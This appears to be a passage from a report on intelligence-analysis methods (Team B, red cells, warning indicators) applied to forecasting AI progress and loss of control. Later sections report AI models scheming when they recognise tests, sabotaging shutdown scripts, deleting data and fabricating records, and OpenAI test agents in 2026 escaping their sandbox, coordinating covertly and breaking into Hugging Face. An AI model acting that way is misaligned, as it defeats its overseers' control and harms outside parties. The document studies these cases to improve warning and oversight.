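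## Red cells, organised dissent and pressure on analysts

The 60 percent judgment on the example question rests mainly on one trend, which most people who follow AI already accept. If everyone in an office accepts it, careful arithmetic will not expose a mistake in it. Somebody has to argue that the trend is wrong, and intelligence agencies have tried several ways of getting someone to do so.

### Four ways to organise disagreement

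A manager assigns a devil's advocate to argue against a judgment, whatever the advocate believes. A rival team writes its own estimate from the same evidence as the first team. A red cell is a small group told to challenge the prevailing assessment or reason as an adversary would. In a role-played exercise, officials act out their response to an invented crisis.

| Practice | What participants receive | What they produce | What it can change |
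|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | A draft judgment and the evidence for it | The strongest case against the draft | The draft's wording, probability or confidence level |
| Rival team | The raw evidence | A second estimate | The official estimate, or readers' view of how far experts agree |
| Red cell | A broad question and freedom to speculate | Short, unconventional papers | Which possibilities readers take seriously |
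| Role-played exercise | A scenario and an official's role | Decisions, and lists of what the players lacked | Plans, and instructions to collectors |

AI developers use "red teaming" differently, to mean attacking a model to find its faults, for instance by trying to trick it into writing malicious software. A company could employ hundreds of people to do this without having anyone question its forecasts.

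### Team B

In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed a "competitive analysis" of Soviet nuclear forces because it thought the official estimates were too low. William Colby, then head of the CIA, delayed a decision, but his successor, George Bush, agreed. *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, describes how three outside teams then received the agencies' data. Two teams studied missile accuracy and air defence. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and became famous as Team B.

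Pipes's team wrote in the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) that its mandate was to see whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates suggested. The organisers deliberately picked members known for "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat and gave them at most twelve weeks.

Team B's main criticism was that official analysts trusted satellites and other technical sources too much, and filled the gaps by assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The criticism had some merit, since analysts had judged in the mid-1960s that Moscow would not try to match the number of American missiles, and it did. In CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on the agency's Soviet estimates, checked many of Team B's own claims against later evidence.

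| Team B in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| The Soviets would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | They had 235 |
| They could secretly turn SS-20 medium-range missiles into intercontinental ones | They converted none |
| They might already have deployed ways of finding submarines without using sound | No such threat appeared |
| Civilian needs had not held back their nuclear forces and were unlikely to | Soviet leaders had just slowed military spending, and did not speed it up for nine years |
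| They could probably reach their goal of keeping casualties in a nuclear war below 10 million | The CIA later calculated 40 million immediate casualties, even with full sheltering and evacuation |

The submarine claim is the clearest example of bad reasoning. Team B knew how much the Soviets were spending on the research, found the lack of any deployed system "difficult to understand", and suggested that they might have deployed one without being detected. Analysts of Iraq later treated failed searches for weapons in much the same way.

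The dispute over missile accuracy had larger consequences. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius around a target within which half the warheads land. Before the exercise, the agencies put this radius at about 470 metres for the first Soviet missiles to carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. Afterwards they generally used about 400 metres. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found figures of 650 to 700 metres in a Soviet official's papers, so the revision moved the estimate further from the truth.

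The agencies then estimated the next versions at 220 to 280 metres, but the real figure was 350 to 430. A warhead's power to destroy a hardened silo falls roughly with the square of this radius, so a radius of 400 metres instead of 250 reduces it by about 60 percent. In 1981 the agencies reported that Soviet missiles could destroy 75 to 80 percent of American Minuteman silos. By Podvig's calculation, the missiles barely reached that level in 1991.

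Writers disagree about how much of this error to blame on the outside teams. The Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* blames their worst-case figures for skewing later CIA estimates. Garthoff thinks the cause was Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978 that seemed to go better than analysts had expected. His explanation fits the larger error well, because those missiles had not yet flown when the teams reported.

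The Senate committee approved of outside reviews in principle and thought the two technical teams had helped. It found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the conclusions of Pipes's team. It also criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate prominent opponents, and regretted that the findings had leaked to the press.

Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise "camouflage" for an effort to make the estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that if the aim was to learn why estimates had been too low, it made sense to pick people who had thought them too low all along. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee could not judge the quality of the two sides' work while refusing to say which side was right.

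Moynihan's example is a good one, because a team of missile-gap sceptics would have been correct. But the sceptics in 1962 and Team B in 1976 would both have argued forcefully, and a reader could not have told from that which team to believe. A one-sided team can show how strong the case for its view is, but someone else has to weigh that case against the alternatives. Garthoff thought 1976 had needed a more imaginative "Team C", since within ten years the Soviet Union was weakening and its new leader was proposing disarmament. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends the exercise, arguing that some of the faults Team B identified persist in American assessments.

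### The CIA Red Cell and Israel's devil's advocate

CIA director George Tenet set up the agency's Red Cell within days of the 11 September 2001 attacks. He wanted contrarian thinkers, and most of the first members were not terrorism specialists. They wrote short papers for senior officials. The papers carried a notice that they were meant to provoke thought, so readers were not supposed to treat them as the agency's judgment.

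WikiLeaks published two of these papers in 2010. In one, the Red Cell asked what would happen if other countries saw the United States as an "exporter of terrorism". It suggested that they might demand that Washington hand over American suspects, and stop handing over their own if it refused. Few analysts would have raised this in an ordinary paper, because their job is to study foreigners. In the other, the Red Cell suggested ways to keep French and German voters supporting the war in Afghanistan, such as having Afghan women speak to European journalists. That is closer to publicity advice than to a challenge, and a unit with so much freedom can easily start giving such advice.

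In 1973 Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel from the air, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. It still judged war unlikely on 5 October, the day before both countries attacked. After an official inquiry, military intelligence created a small review office whose officers argue against the main research department's judgments. The office is nicknamed *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its officers can send their papers to the head of military intelligence and to senior decision-makers, so the department they criticise cannot block them.

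The office still existed on 7 October 2023, when Israel was surprised again, this time by Hamas. That failure does not prove the office is useless, because outsiders cannot count the errors it prevented. But colleagues may learn to discount a person who must always disagree. Neither Israel nor the CIA has published how often such papers changed a judgment, or how often the change was an improvement.

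### Does dissent improve judgment?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award. Nemeth's team had scripted everyone else's arguments. Each participant learned that others in the group also favoured a low award, and in some groups one person argued for a high one. The team presented this dissenter either as sincere or as playing devil's advocate on request, with the same arguments in both cases. When participants then listed their thoughts, the sincere dissenter had prompted more original thinking, while the assigned one tended to prompt further reasons for the view they already held.

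In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that a sincere dissenter was better than all three versions of a devil's advocate they tested. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explained that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

These experiments measured the ideas people came up with, not whether they reached the right answer. *Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006) reports an experiment that did have a right answer. 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates, and could identify the best one only by combining what each member knew. Groups that began by agreeing on a worse candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began by disagreeing did better, even when no member had initially favoured the best candidate. In another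 experiment, with 201 employees and managers, real disagreement also did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking only for information that supported the option they already preferred.

Stephen Coulthart was more favourable to devil's advocacy. In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, he reviewed research on twelve structured techniques, using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three, including devil's advocacy, and concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis. His experiment with 21 graduate students supported two of his other findings, but not the one about conflict. His ratings also need some caution because ACH, another of the three techniques, has done poorly in later experiments.

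Coulthart and Nemeth may both be right, because assigned dissent can be better than no dissent and still worse than sincere dissent. If so, a manager should first look for a colleague who really disagrees and appoint an advocate only if there isn't one. All of this evidence comes from short tasks, mostly among people who had no long working relationship to protect, whereas an analyst who disagrees sincerely for years may suffer for it.

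A speaker's rank also affects whether a group accepts a correct answer. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) describes a 1950s experiment with American bomber crews. When the pilot knew the correct answer to a problem, 94 percent of the group accepted it, compared with 80 percent when the navigator knew it and 63 percent when the gunner did. An office that staffs its red cell with junior employees is therefore likely to dismiss some correct warnings.

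### Two memos for an AI red cell

Many officials expect AI to improve in steps small enough, and public enough, for them to react to each one. A red cell could attack that view in a memo like this:

> It is March 2028. Officials have just learned that a developer has had a model capable of month-long software projects since early 2027. The company used it for research and sold weaker models, which improved at the usual pace, so the leaderboards showed nothing unusual. There were signs in 2026 that this could happen. Anthropic and OpenAI both had strong models that the public could not use, one hard mathematics test went from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months, and METR found that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research. The secrecy is the least plausible part of this story, because staff talk and a company gives up a great deal of money by not selling its best product.

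Many AI researchers hold a different assumption, that rapid progress will continue. The same red cell could write against it:

> It is December 2028, and no model can finish half of a set of month-long projects. Scores kept rising on tasks that a computer can mark, because developers could train on them. But long projects turned out to depend on skills that are hard to mark, such as noticing that a plan is wrong or working out what a client meant. Each new attempt cost more, and investors lost patience. There were signs of this in 2026, when leading models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees and METR found no use for the new tests that models designed. The weakest part of this story is that sceptics have named many limits they expected to last, and models soon passed a lot of them.

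Both memos can be useful even if they are improbable, because they let readers work out how far the official estimate would move if part of either story were true. The earlier calculation assumed that internal models were four months ahead and gave 64 percent before a small deduction. If the lead were ten months instead, three of the four dates in that calculation would fall in or before March 2027. With illustrative chances of 95 percent for the earliest date, 90 percent for the two in March 2027 and 20 percent for the last, the total would rise to 83 percent. The second memo would lower the estimate towards the 51 percent that the same calculation gives if real projects are probably harder than METR's tasks.

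Nemeth's results suggest that each story should be written by someone who believes it. That should be easy in AI, where both stories have many sincere believers.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has run the best-documented role-played exercises on AI. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.) In each two-hour simulation, which needs no preparation, ten to sixteen players act as the president's senior national security advisers. They discuss a crisis, hear how it has developed, and discuss it again.

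*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack on robots, vehicles and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading through the world's networks.

The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they wanted to prepare for a possible move against Taiwan, but if they blamed a runaway AI, they wanted China's urgent help in shutting down networks. They could not do both, so they asked for a way to trace such attacks quickly. They also wanted tougher infrastructure and a response plan, which they believed the government lacked.

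*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario that is closer to capability assessment. The players hear that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months. Then an American company says it has already built AGI and asks for government support. The players had to judge whether these claims were true. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action.

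*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a later exercise, proposes remedies including more intelligence work and better monitoring of how AI capabilities spread. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers.

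RAND wrote the AI attack on Los Angeles into the scenario, so the exercises are not evidence that one will happen. Girven, one of the organisers, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises are better evidence of what officials would want to know, though that depends on who plays. According to the published figures, current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the Robot Insurgency runs, and analysts filled the rest. One run had nine junior analysts and no senior official. RAND staff also wrote the scenarios, took the notes and picked out the themes.

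The example question would suit this format. The organisers could tell officials that a company claims its model completes half of a set of month-long projects, and record which evidence the officials ask for before they act. Collectors could then start looking for that evidence before a company actually makes such a claim.

### Pressure on analysts

Pressure on analysts often comes as a request to reconsider. In 1969 the CIA's draft estimate on Soviet missiles contradicted a public statement by the defence secretary, Melvin Laird. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, asked the agency's director to "clarify" the point, and the estimators changed the wording but kept the finding. A few months later, an aide to Laird objected to a paragraph in the next estimate that said the Soviets could not hope to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. The director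 removed the paragraph, but the State Department's intelligence bureau put it back as its own dissent, so readers still saw it.

Accusations of bias run in both directions. Team B accused the official estimators of playing down Soviet strength to protect arms control talks. It pointed out that their judgments about the cost of Soviet missile defences had changed in step with American policy, without any obvious new evidence. According to The Space Review, military analysts credited the Soviet Backfire bomber with a longer range than the CIA did. This technical dispute had political stakes, because a longer range would have been a reason to include the bomber in an arms treaty.

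Several groups have a stake in estimates of AI capabilities. AI developers want to impress investors without alarming regulators. A security agency can use an alarming estimate of Chinese AI to ask for money, while officials who oppose regulation have reason to prefer reassuring estimates. Charities that fund research on catastrophic risk may mostly support people who already expect catastrophe, even without asking for any particular result.

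In writing up RAND's exercises, Smith and colleagues list their donors, who include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, all long-standing supporters of work on AI risk. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. That may well be true, but it leaves open who chose to study runaway AI. Disclosure at least lets readers take the donors' possible influence on that choice into account.

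### The objection that threat-finders feed an arms race

A body set up to look for threats has a strong incentive to find them, because its staff need their work to matter and people rarely punish a false alarm as severely as a missed attack. If it overestimates a rival, the government may build more weapons, and the rival will respond. Critics of Team B say this happened. Several of its allies took senior posts under President Reagan, and the fear that American missiles were vulnerable helped to justify a large nuclear build-up. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Soviet officials later told interviewers that they had thought the United States was preparing to strike first. They had seen in satellite pictures that American silos were poorly protected, and concluded that the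 missiles must be meant for a first strike.

Players in RAND's game grew more willing to risk a confrontation when they believed the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead. An inflated estimate of Chinese progress could therefore lead Washington to cut safety testing, and Beijing might do the same after reading about it.

But abolishing the special body would not solve the problem. The ordinary estimates overstated the pace of Soviet nuclear modernisation every year from 1974 to 1986, both before and after Team B. Estimates can also be too low, as they were for Soviet missiles in the later 1960s and for Biopreparat, and a government that looked only for reassurance would have missed both.

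A better answer is for the body's managers to require it to argue against high and low estimates equally often, as in the two memos above. They could also keep it away from decisions about weapons, export controls and regulation, so that it gains nothing from an alarming conclusion. Its funding could be a fixed grant for several years that neither a developer nor a security agency could cut after an unwelcome paper. Separate funding may not stop members' opinions from deciding the result, though, as happened with Pipes's team, which had no agency budget to defend. The Senate committee's remedy was to choose panels with a broad range of views.

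Published dissents help too, because they show readers a view that a majority or a minister would rather leave out. The State Department's 1969 footnote was correct. But Air Force intelligence also dissented, repeating in most estimates for about thirty years that Moscow sought decisive military superiority. Readers could not easily tell a brave minority from a stubborn one, because the dissents seldom gave a probability or a date by which events could prove them wrong.

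## Choosing warning signs and deciding when to act

Analysts who disagree can make their dispute testable by naming in advance the events that would change their minds. Intelligence agencies have long done this to anticipate surprise attacks, a practice called indications and warning. An indicator is an observable event, chosen beforehand, that should change a stated probability if it occurs.

### From a feared event to a watch list

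Cynthia Grabo, who spent decades watching for Soviet attacks as a US analyst, wrote the standard account of the method in a classified handbook, later published as *Anticipating Surprise*. The analyst starts by imagining the steps that would lead to the event. Before an army invades, it has to stock fuel and ammunition near the border, bring its units up to strength and move field hospitals forward. The analyst lists the observable steps and asks collectors to watch for each. Analysts and officials also agree in advance what each sighting will change, such as the stated probability, the number of satellite passes or the readiness of their own troops. Without such an agreement, people can easily explain away each sighting as it comes in.

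The best indicators are things an adversary would be unlikely to do unless it were preparing to attack. Armies hold exercises every year, so tanks near a border are weak evidence by themselves. In the summer of 1968 the Soviet army took reservists and lorries away from the harvest, which was a large sacrifice for an exercise, and in August it invaded Czechoslovakia. Grabo also insisted that a warning achieves nothing until someone who can act on it believes it.

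Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) explains why collecting the right reports is not enough. She distinguished signals, which point to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading reports that surround them. In autumn 1941, American codebreakers read a message from Tokyo asking its consulate in Honolulu exactly where ships lay in Pearl Harbor. Tokyo had also been asking about ships in other ports, and American officers took the request for ordinary thoroughness. The message looked like an obvious clue only after the attack. A short list of well-chosen indicators makes it easier to pick out the few reports that matter.

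### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose an event has a 5 percent chance of happening, and an indicator appears in 90 percent of cases where the event is coming and 10 percent of cases where it is not. In 1,000 cases, the event is coming in 50, and the indicator appears in 45 of those. It also appears in 95 of the other 950. The event is coming in only 45 of the 140 cases where the indicator appears, so seeing the indicator raises the probability from 5 percent to about 32 percent.

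Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching the last few true cases. Even if the indicator appeared in every true case, seeing it would raise the probability to only about 34 percent. If it appeared in 1 percent of false cases instead of 10, seeing it would raise the probability to 83 percent. The absence of this indicator is also informative, since it lowers the probability from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent.

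A second indicator can add a lot or nothing, depending on how much it overlaps with the first. The table covers cases where the first has already appeared.

| Second indicator | Appears in true cases | Appears in false cases | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 90% | 10% | 81% |
| Partly overlapping | 95% | 50% | 47% |
| A duplicate, such as a second alarm wired to the same sensor | 100% | 100% | 32% |

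Whether 32 percent is enough to act on depends on the action. In simple terms, acting is worthwhile if the loss it causes is smaller than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability. At 32 percent, an official should be willing to accept a loss up to about a third as large as the one the action would prevent. Pausing a computer test for a day causes little loss, so it may be justified at 5 percent, while shutting down a data centre causes much more and may not be justified even at 50 percent.

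### Indicators for loss of control over AI

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies indications and warning to AI and was written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. It defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has departed so far from its limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or undo the results. It draws mainly on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts in 2025.

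In the paper, an indicator is a behaviour to look for, and an indication is a documented case of that behaviour. The paper proposes seven indicators and describes eleven cases, some of which are in the table.

| Indicator | Meaning | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to obey | Models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | Models learned to target the 2 percent of users who were susceptible and behaved normally with the rest |
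| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | A coding assistant deleted a company's live database and made up more than 4,000 user records |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or outside help without approval | None assigned |
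| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that works in training and fails elsewhere | A game-playing program trained with coins at the far right ran past coins placed elsewhere |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour in use | Versions of ChatGPT from different months behaved differently |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators have appeared, but they assign none of their cases to unauthorised resource acquisition. One case that would fit is a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, in which the model got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. The evidence for drift is weaker than they suggest, because the study they cite compared versions that OpenAI had updated and did not establish that the models lost their safety training through use.

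The warning scale runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where control has failed and harm is widespread. At Level 1, the behaviours appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers a consistent pattern of them. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm.

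These levels are hard to apply consistently. The database deletion was an isolated incident, which suggests Level 2. But it also did measurable harm and involved concealment, and the paper links it to three indicators, which suggests Level 4. The paper does not assign a current level.

The framework also lacks the numbers needed to calculate how likely a warning is to be a false alarm. Many current models deceive people in some laboratory tests, and they would probably do so whether or not a loss of control was coming, so another such result should barely change anyone's estimate of how likely that is. A rise in how often models deceive people in ordinary use, measured the same way each year, would be more informative.

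### Triggers, surprises and thresholds

Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend "clear reassessment triggers". For example, officials should revise plans that assume slow progress if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects by themselves, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also recommend matching the response to the kind of evidence. Security measures should begin once AI systems have demonstrated the abilities, while help for workers can wait until effects on jobs are observed, although governments would have to set up the programmes beforehand.

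The software trigger may be close, since the longest tasks that leading models can finish reportedly take a person about a week. The research trigger is harder to use, because "half" could refer to tasks, working hours or results. A company whose AI writes 90 percent of its code may still rely on people for most decisions about what to try, and outsiders would need its internal data to know whether it does.

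Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as trip wires that set off an automatic response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on tests designed to last for years, but no single result changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a threshold means once a model reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. This is a good reason not to tie a new law to a test score, but a weaker objection to small automatic steps, such as ordering a second test.

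*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), written for the Hoover Institution, sets no triggers for action and puts much of the blame for surprise on the people who receive warnings. Officials may hear a warning too early, think the event improbable, be busy with a current crisis or dislike what the warning implies for their plans. DeepSeek's model shocked policymakers in January 2025 but not most AI researchers, because Chinese papers, patents and commercial activity had shown the progress. Officials seldom spoke to the researchers who followed these sources.

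Langan Riekhof and Lin's remedies aim to improve action more than forecasting. Governments would rehearse response plans and appoint someone to argue for preparing against unlikely events. After a surprise, reviewers would ask why officials made no plans and what the consequences of their inaction were. Inquiries into intelligence failures tend to concentrate on the analysts, so this would correct an imbalance. Langan Riekhof and Lin also advise scanning papers, patents and markets widely and continuously. Doing so without a list of indicators would make Wohlstetter's problem worse, and they acknowledge that sorting the material is the fundamental challenge.

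AI developers' safety policies come closest to a real trip wire, because they state that the company will add specified safeguards if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. In 2025 Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. OpenAI's "high" threshold for the same risk was a model that helped as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model could easily cross one threshold without crossing the other.

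Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold, and that competition tends to defeat voluntary restraint. The developer judges the result and also has to bear the burden of responding, so it has a reason to find that a model falls just short. Anthropic acted without confirmation in May 2025, when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. Acting on doubt leads to more false alarms, but it removes the incentive to leave the question unsettled.

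### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), around 1,200 agents had been communicating without permission, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI said the break-in was a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

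The first two entries in the table below come from *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). The source for the July outage is *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
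| 27 June | An alert, which they traced to agents using the message board to move through the network | On-call staff decided not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | An outage in an internal software tool that the agents had been misusing | They rebuilt the tool and resumed the tests |

The main attack began on 8 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

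At least one published indicator had therefore appeared about six weeks before the attack. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had listed access to restricted networks under unauthorised resource acquisition, and suggested looking for unexpected network connections. Their definition of manipulation includes AI systems working together to get around security controls. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also gave a more general warning, finding that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions and that some monitoring systems could be disabled or fooled.

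OpenAI's staff saw the signs and investigated some of them, but they did not stop the tests. They had not agreed on what to change if they saw a sign, which is a step in Grabo's method. They also collected incomplete information. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards so that the tests would reveal the models' full abilities, and it concluded that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

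The warning levels would not have helped much. Until July the known behaviour had occurred only in internal tests, which puts it at Level 1, or at Level 2 if repeated findings count. The scale ranks tests as safer than real use, but here the danger came from a test. Regulators might not have heard about it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that European reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work.

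OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But hindsight makes them look clearer than they were at the time, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar alerts its staff handled that spring without harm following. Sabin reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, so staff may have come to see this as routine.

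Even so, staff could have justified a pause without being certain. If they had put the chance of a serious escape at only 5 percent, pausing would have been worthwhile as long as the harm from the delay was less than a twentieth of the damage the pause would prevent. Delaying an internal test by a few days probably met that condition.

### Five indicators for the example question

An analyst might give a 60 percent chance that some developer will have a model capable of month-long projects by the end of 2027. That analyst could watch for the following events. All the percentages are illustrative.

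| Indicator | Who watches | Chance of seeing it if the answer is yes / no | The 60% becomes, if seen / not seen | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 30 April 2027, METR reports a time horizon of at least 90 hours for a public model | The analyst | 60% / 20% | 82% / 43% | Commission a test on month-long projects |
| By 30 June 2027, engineers accept at least half of a model's attempts at 20 new two-week projects | An outside tester | 40% / 5% | 92% / 49% | Review every plan that assumes slower progress |
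| By 30 June 2027, a developer's auditors or named staff say its agents finish month-long jobs | Interviewers and readers of system cards | 60% / 30% | 75% / 46% | Ask for logs and the number of attempts |
| By 30 September 2027, a developer sells month-long software projects at a fixed price, with a refund if the buyer rejects the work | Business reporters and buyers | 30% / 10% | 82% / 54% | Survey buyers on how often they reject work |
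| By 30 September 2027, two successive leading models improve on machine-scored tests but not on projects that people judge | Evaluators such as Epoch AI | 10% / 40% | 27% / 69% | Investigate which skills the models lack |

The 90-hour mark comes from extending the two trends considered earlier. Starting from 40 hours in mid-November 2026, the horizon would reach about 115 hours by the end of April if it doubled every 3.6 months, and about 69 if it doubled every seven. Both trends would reach a mark below about 69 hours by then, so such a mark would be poor at distinguishing them.

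A company can easily claim that its agents finish long projects, but offering refunds would be expensive if the claim were false. That makes the refund the same kind of evidence as the lorries taken from the Soviet harvest. The list includes the indicator about machine-scored tests because a list of only signs of progress would encourage the analyst to look for progress.

The indicators overlap, so the analyst should not multiply their effects as if they were independent. If both METR's result and a pass on the two-week test appeared, doing so would raise the estimate to 97 percent. But a model with a 90-hour horizon is more likely to pass a two-week test whether the answer turns out to be yes or no. If, after METR's result, a pass were only three times as likely with a yes as with a no, instead of eight times, the estimate would be 93 percent, leaving a 7 percent chance of a no instead of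 3 percent.

### Warnings that prevent the event

A successful warning can look like a false alarm, as the 1995 warning about India's nuclear test preparations did. In May 1973, Israel's chief of staff put the army on a costly alert over the threat of war. No attack came, and historians still disagree about whether Egypt had seriously planned one for that month. People remembered the alert as a mistake, which made another one harder to justify in October, when Egypt did attack.

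The same uncertainty now applies to AI. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some work on its models and delayed GPT-6 Astra, according to Sabin. A quiet period after such a pause could mean that the pause worked or that there was little danger to begin with.

Analysts can reduce this ambiguity by making two forecasts. For example, they might give a 30 percent chance of another escape within six months if testing continues unchanged, and 10 percent if the developer disconnects its test machines from the internet. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts because officials need to know how much their choices would change the outcome. If the developer disconnects the machines, reviewers should score only the 10 percent forecast. They can still check whether the danger was real, for instance by counting the escape attempts the new barriers stopped.

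Warnings can also make the events they predict more likely. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, an observation about how quickly computer chips improve that chipmakers came to treat as a target they had to meet. Similarly, a published forecast of month-long AI projects by 2027 might lead investors to fund them.

### Alarm fatigue

In June 1940 Washington ordered the army in Hawaii to prepare for a possible Japanese raid. The troops stayed on alert for weeks, but no raid came. Wohlstetter thought such false alarms dulled the response to later warnings, including those of late 1941.

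Longer watch lists produce more false alarms. If an office tracks 20 unrelated indicators and each has a 10 percent chance of appearing falsely in a given year, the office should expect an average of two false alarms a year and has an 88 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.9^20). With five such indicators, the chance of at least one falls to 41 percent.

Keeping the first response small also helps. The 111 false alerts before the first Soviet atomic test did not discredit the American detection system, probably because each one led only to further checks. An AI developer could similarly respond to a first alert by pausing one test and having someone outside the team read the logs, and reserve a company-wide halt for stronger evidence. It should also count false alerts, because staff cannot judge a new alert without knowing how often earlier ones were false.

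### When decisions take longer than the warning allows

Constantin reports that the agents did much of the damage within 13 hours of reaching Hugging Face. A committee that meets weekly could not have intervened at that stage. The useful decisions were those of late May and June, when the evidence was weaker but there was still time to act.

Similarly, indicators based on public models may appear only after the event they are meant to warn about. Suppose internal models are four months ahead of public ones and horizons double every 3.6 months. When a public model reaches a horizon of 90 hours, the best internal model would be at about 194 hours, past the 160 working hours of a month-long project.

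An official who needs six months to prepare would have to start ten months before public models reach 160 hours. At this pace, that means starting when public models reach about 23 hours, which they have already passed. If real projects are as hard as METR tasks four times as long, the official could wait until public models reached about 93 hours, and a 90-hour reading would give roughly the six months needed. Because a 90-hour reading could come in time or too late, depending on how hard real projects are, there is good reason to begin cheap preparations before it appears.

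Governments can also shorten the time they need to act by preparing in advance. Mengesha and colleagues argue that states must know well before a model crosses a threshold who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. In a pilot study, they rated how useful government powers, such as cutting off a model's computing power, would be in AI crises. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that officials could not use the power in time without preparing it first. This result is tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 such powers, with at most two ratings of each.

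Preparing for the wrong version of an event can waste the effort. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a disease that spread widely among people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. Powers that would help in many crises are therefore more useful than a detailed plan for one. In tests like OpenAI's, for example, on-call staff could have the authority to stop any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission, and a senior manager would have to approve restarting it.

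## Scoring forecasts of AI progress

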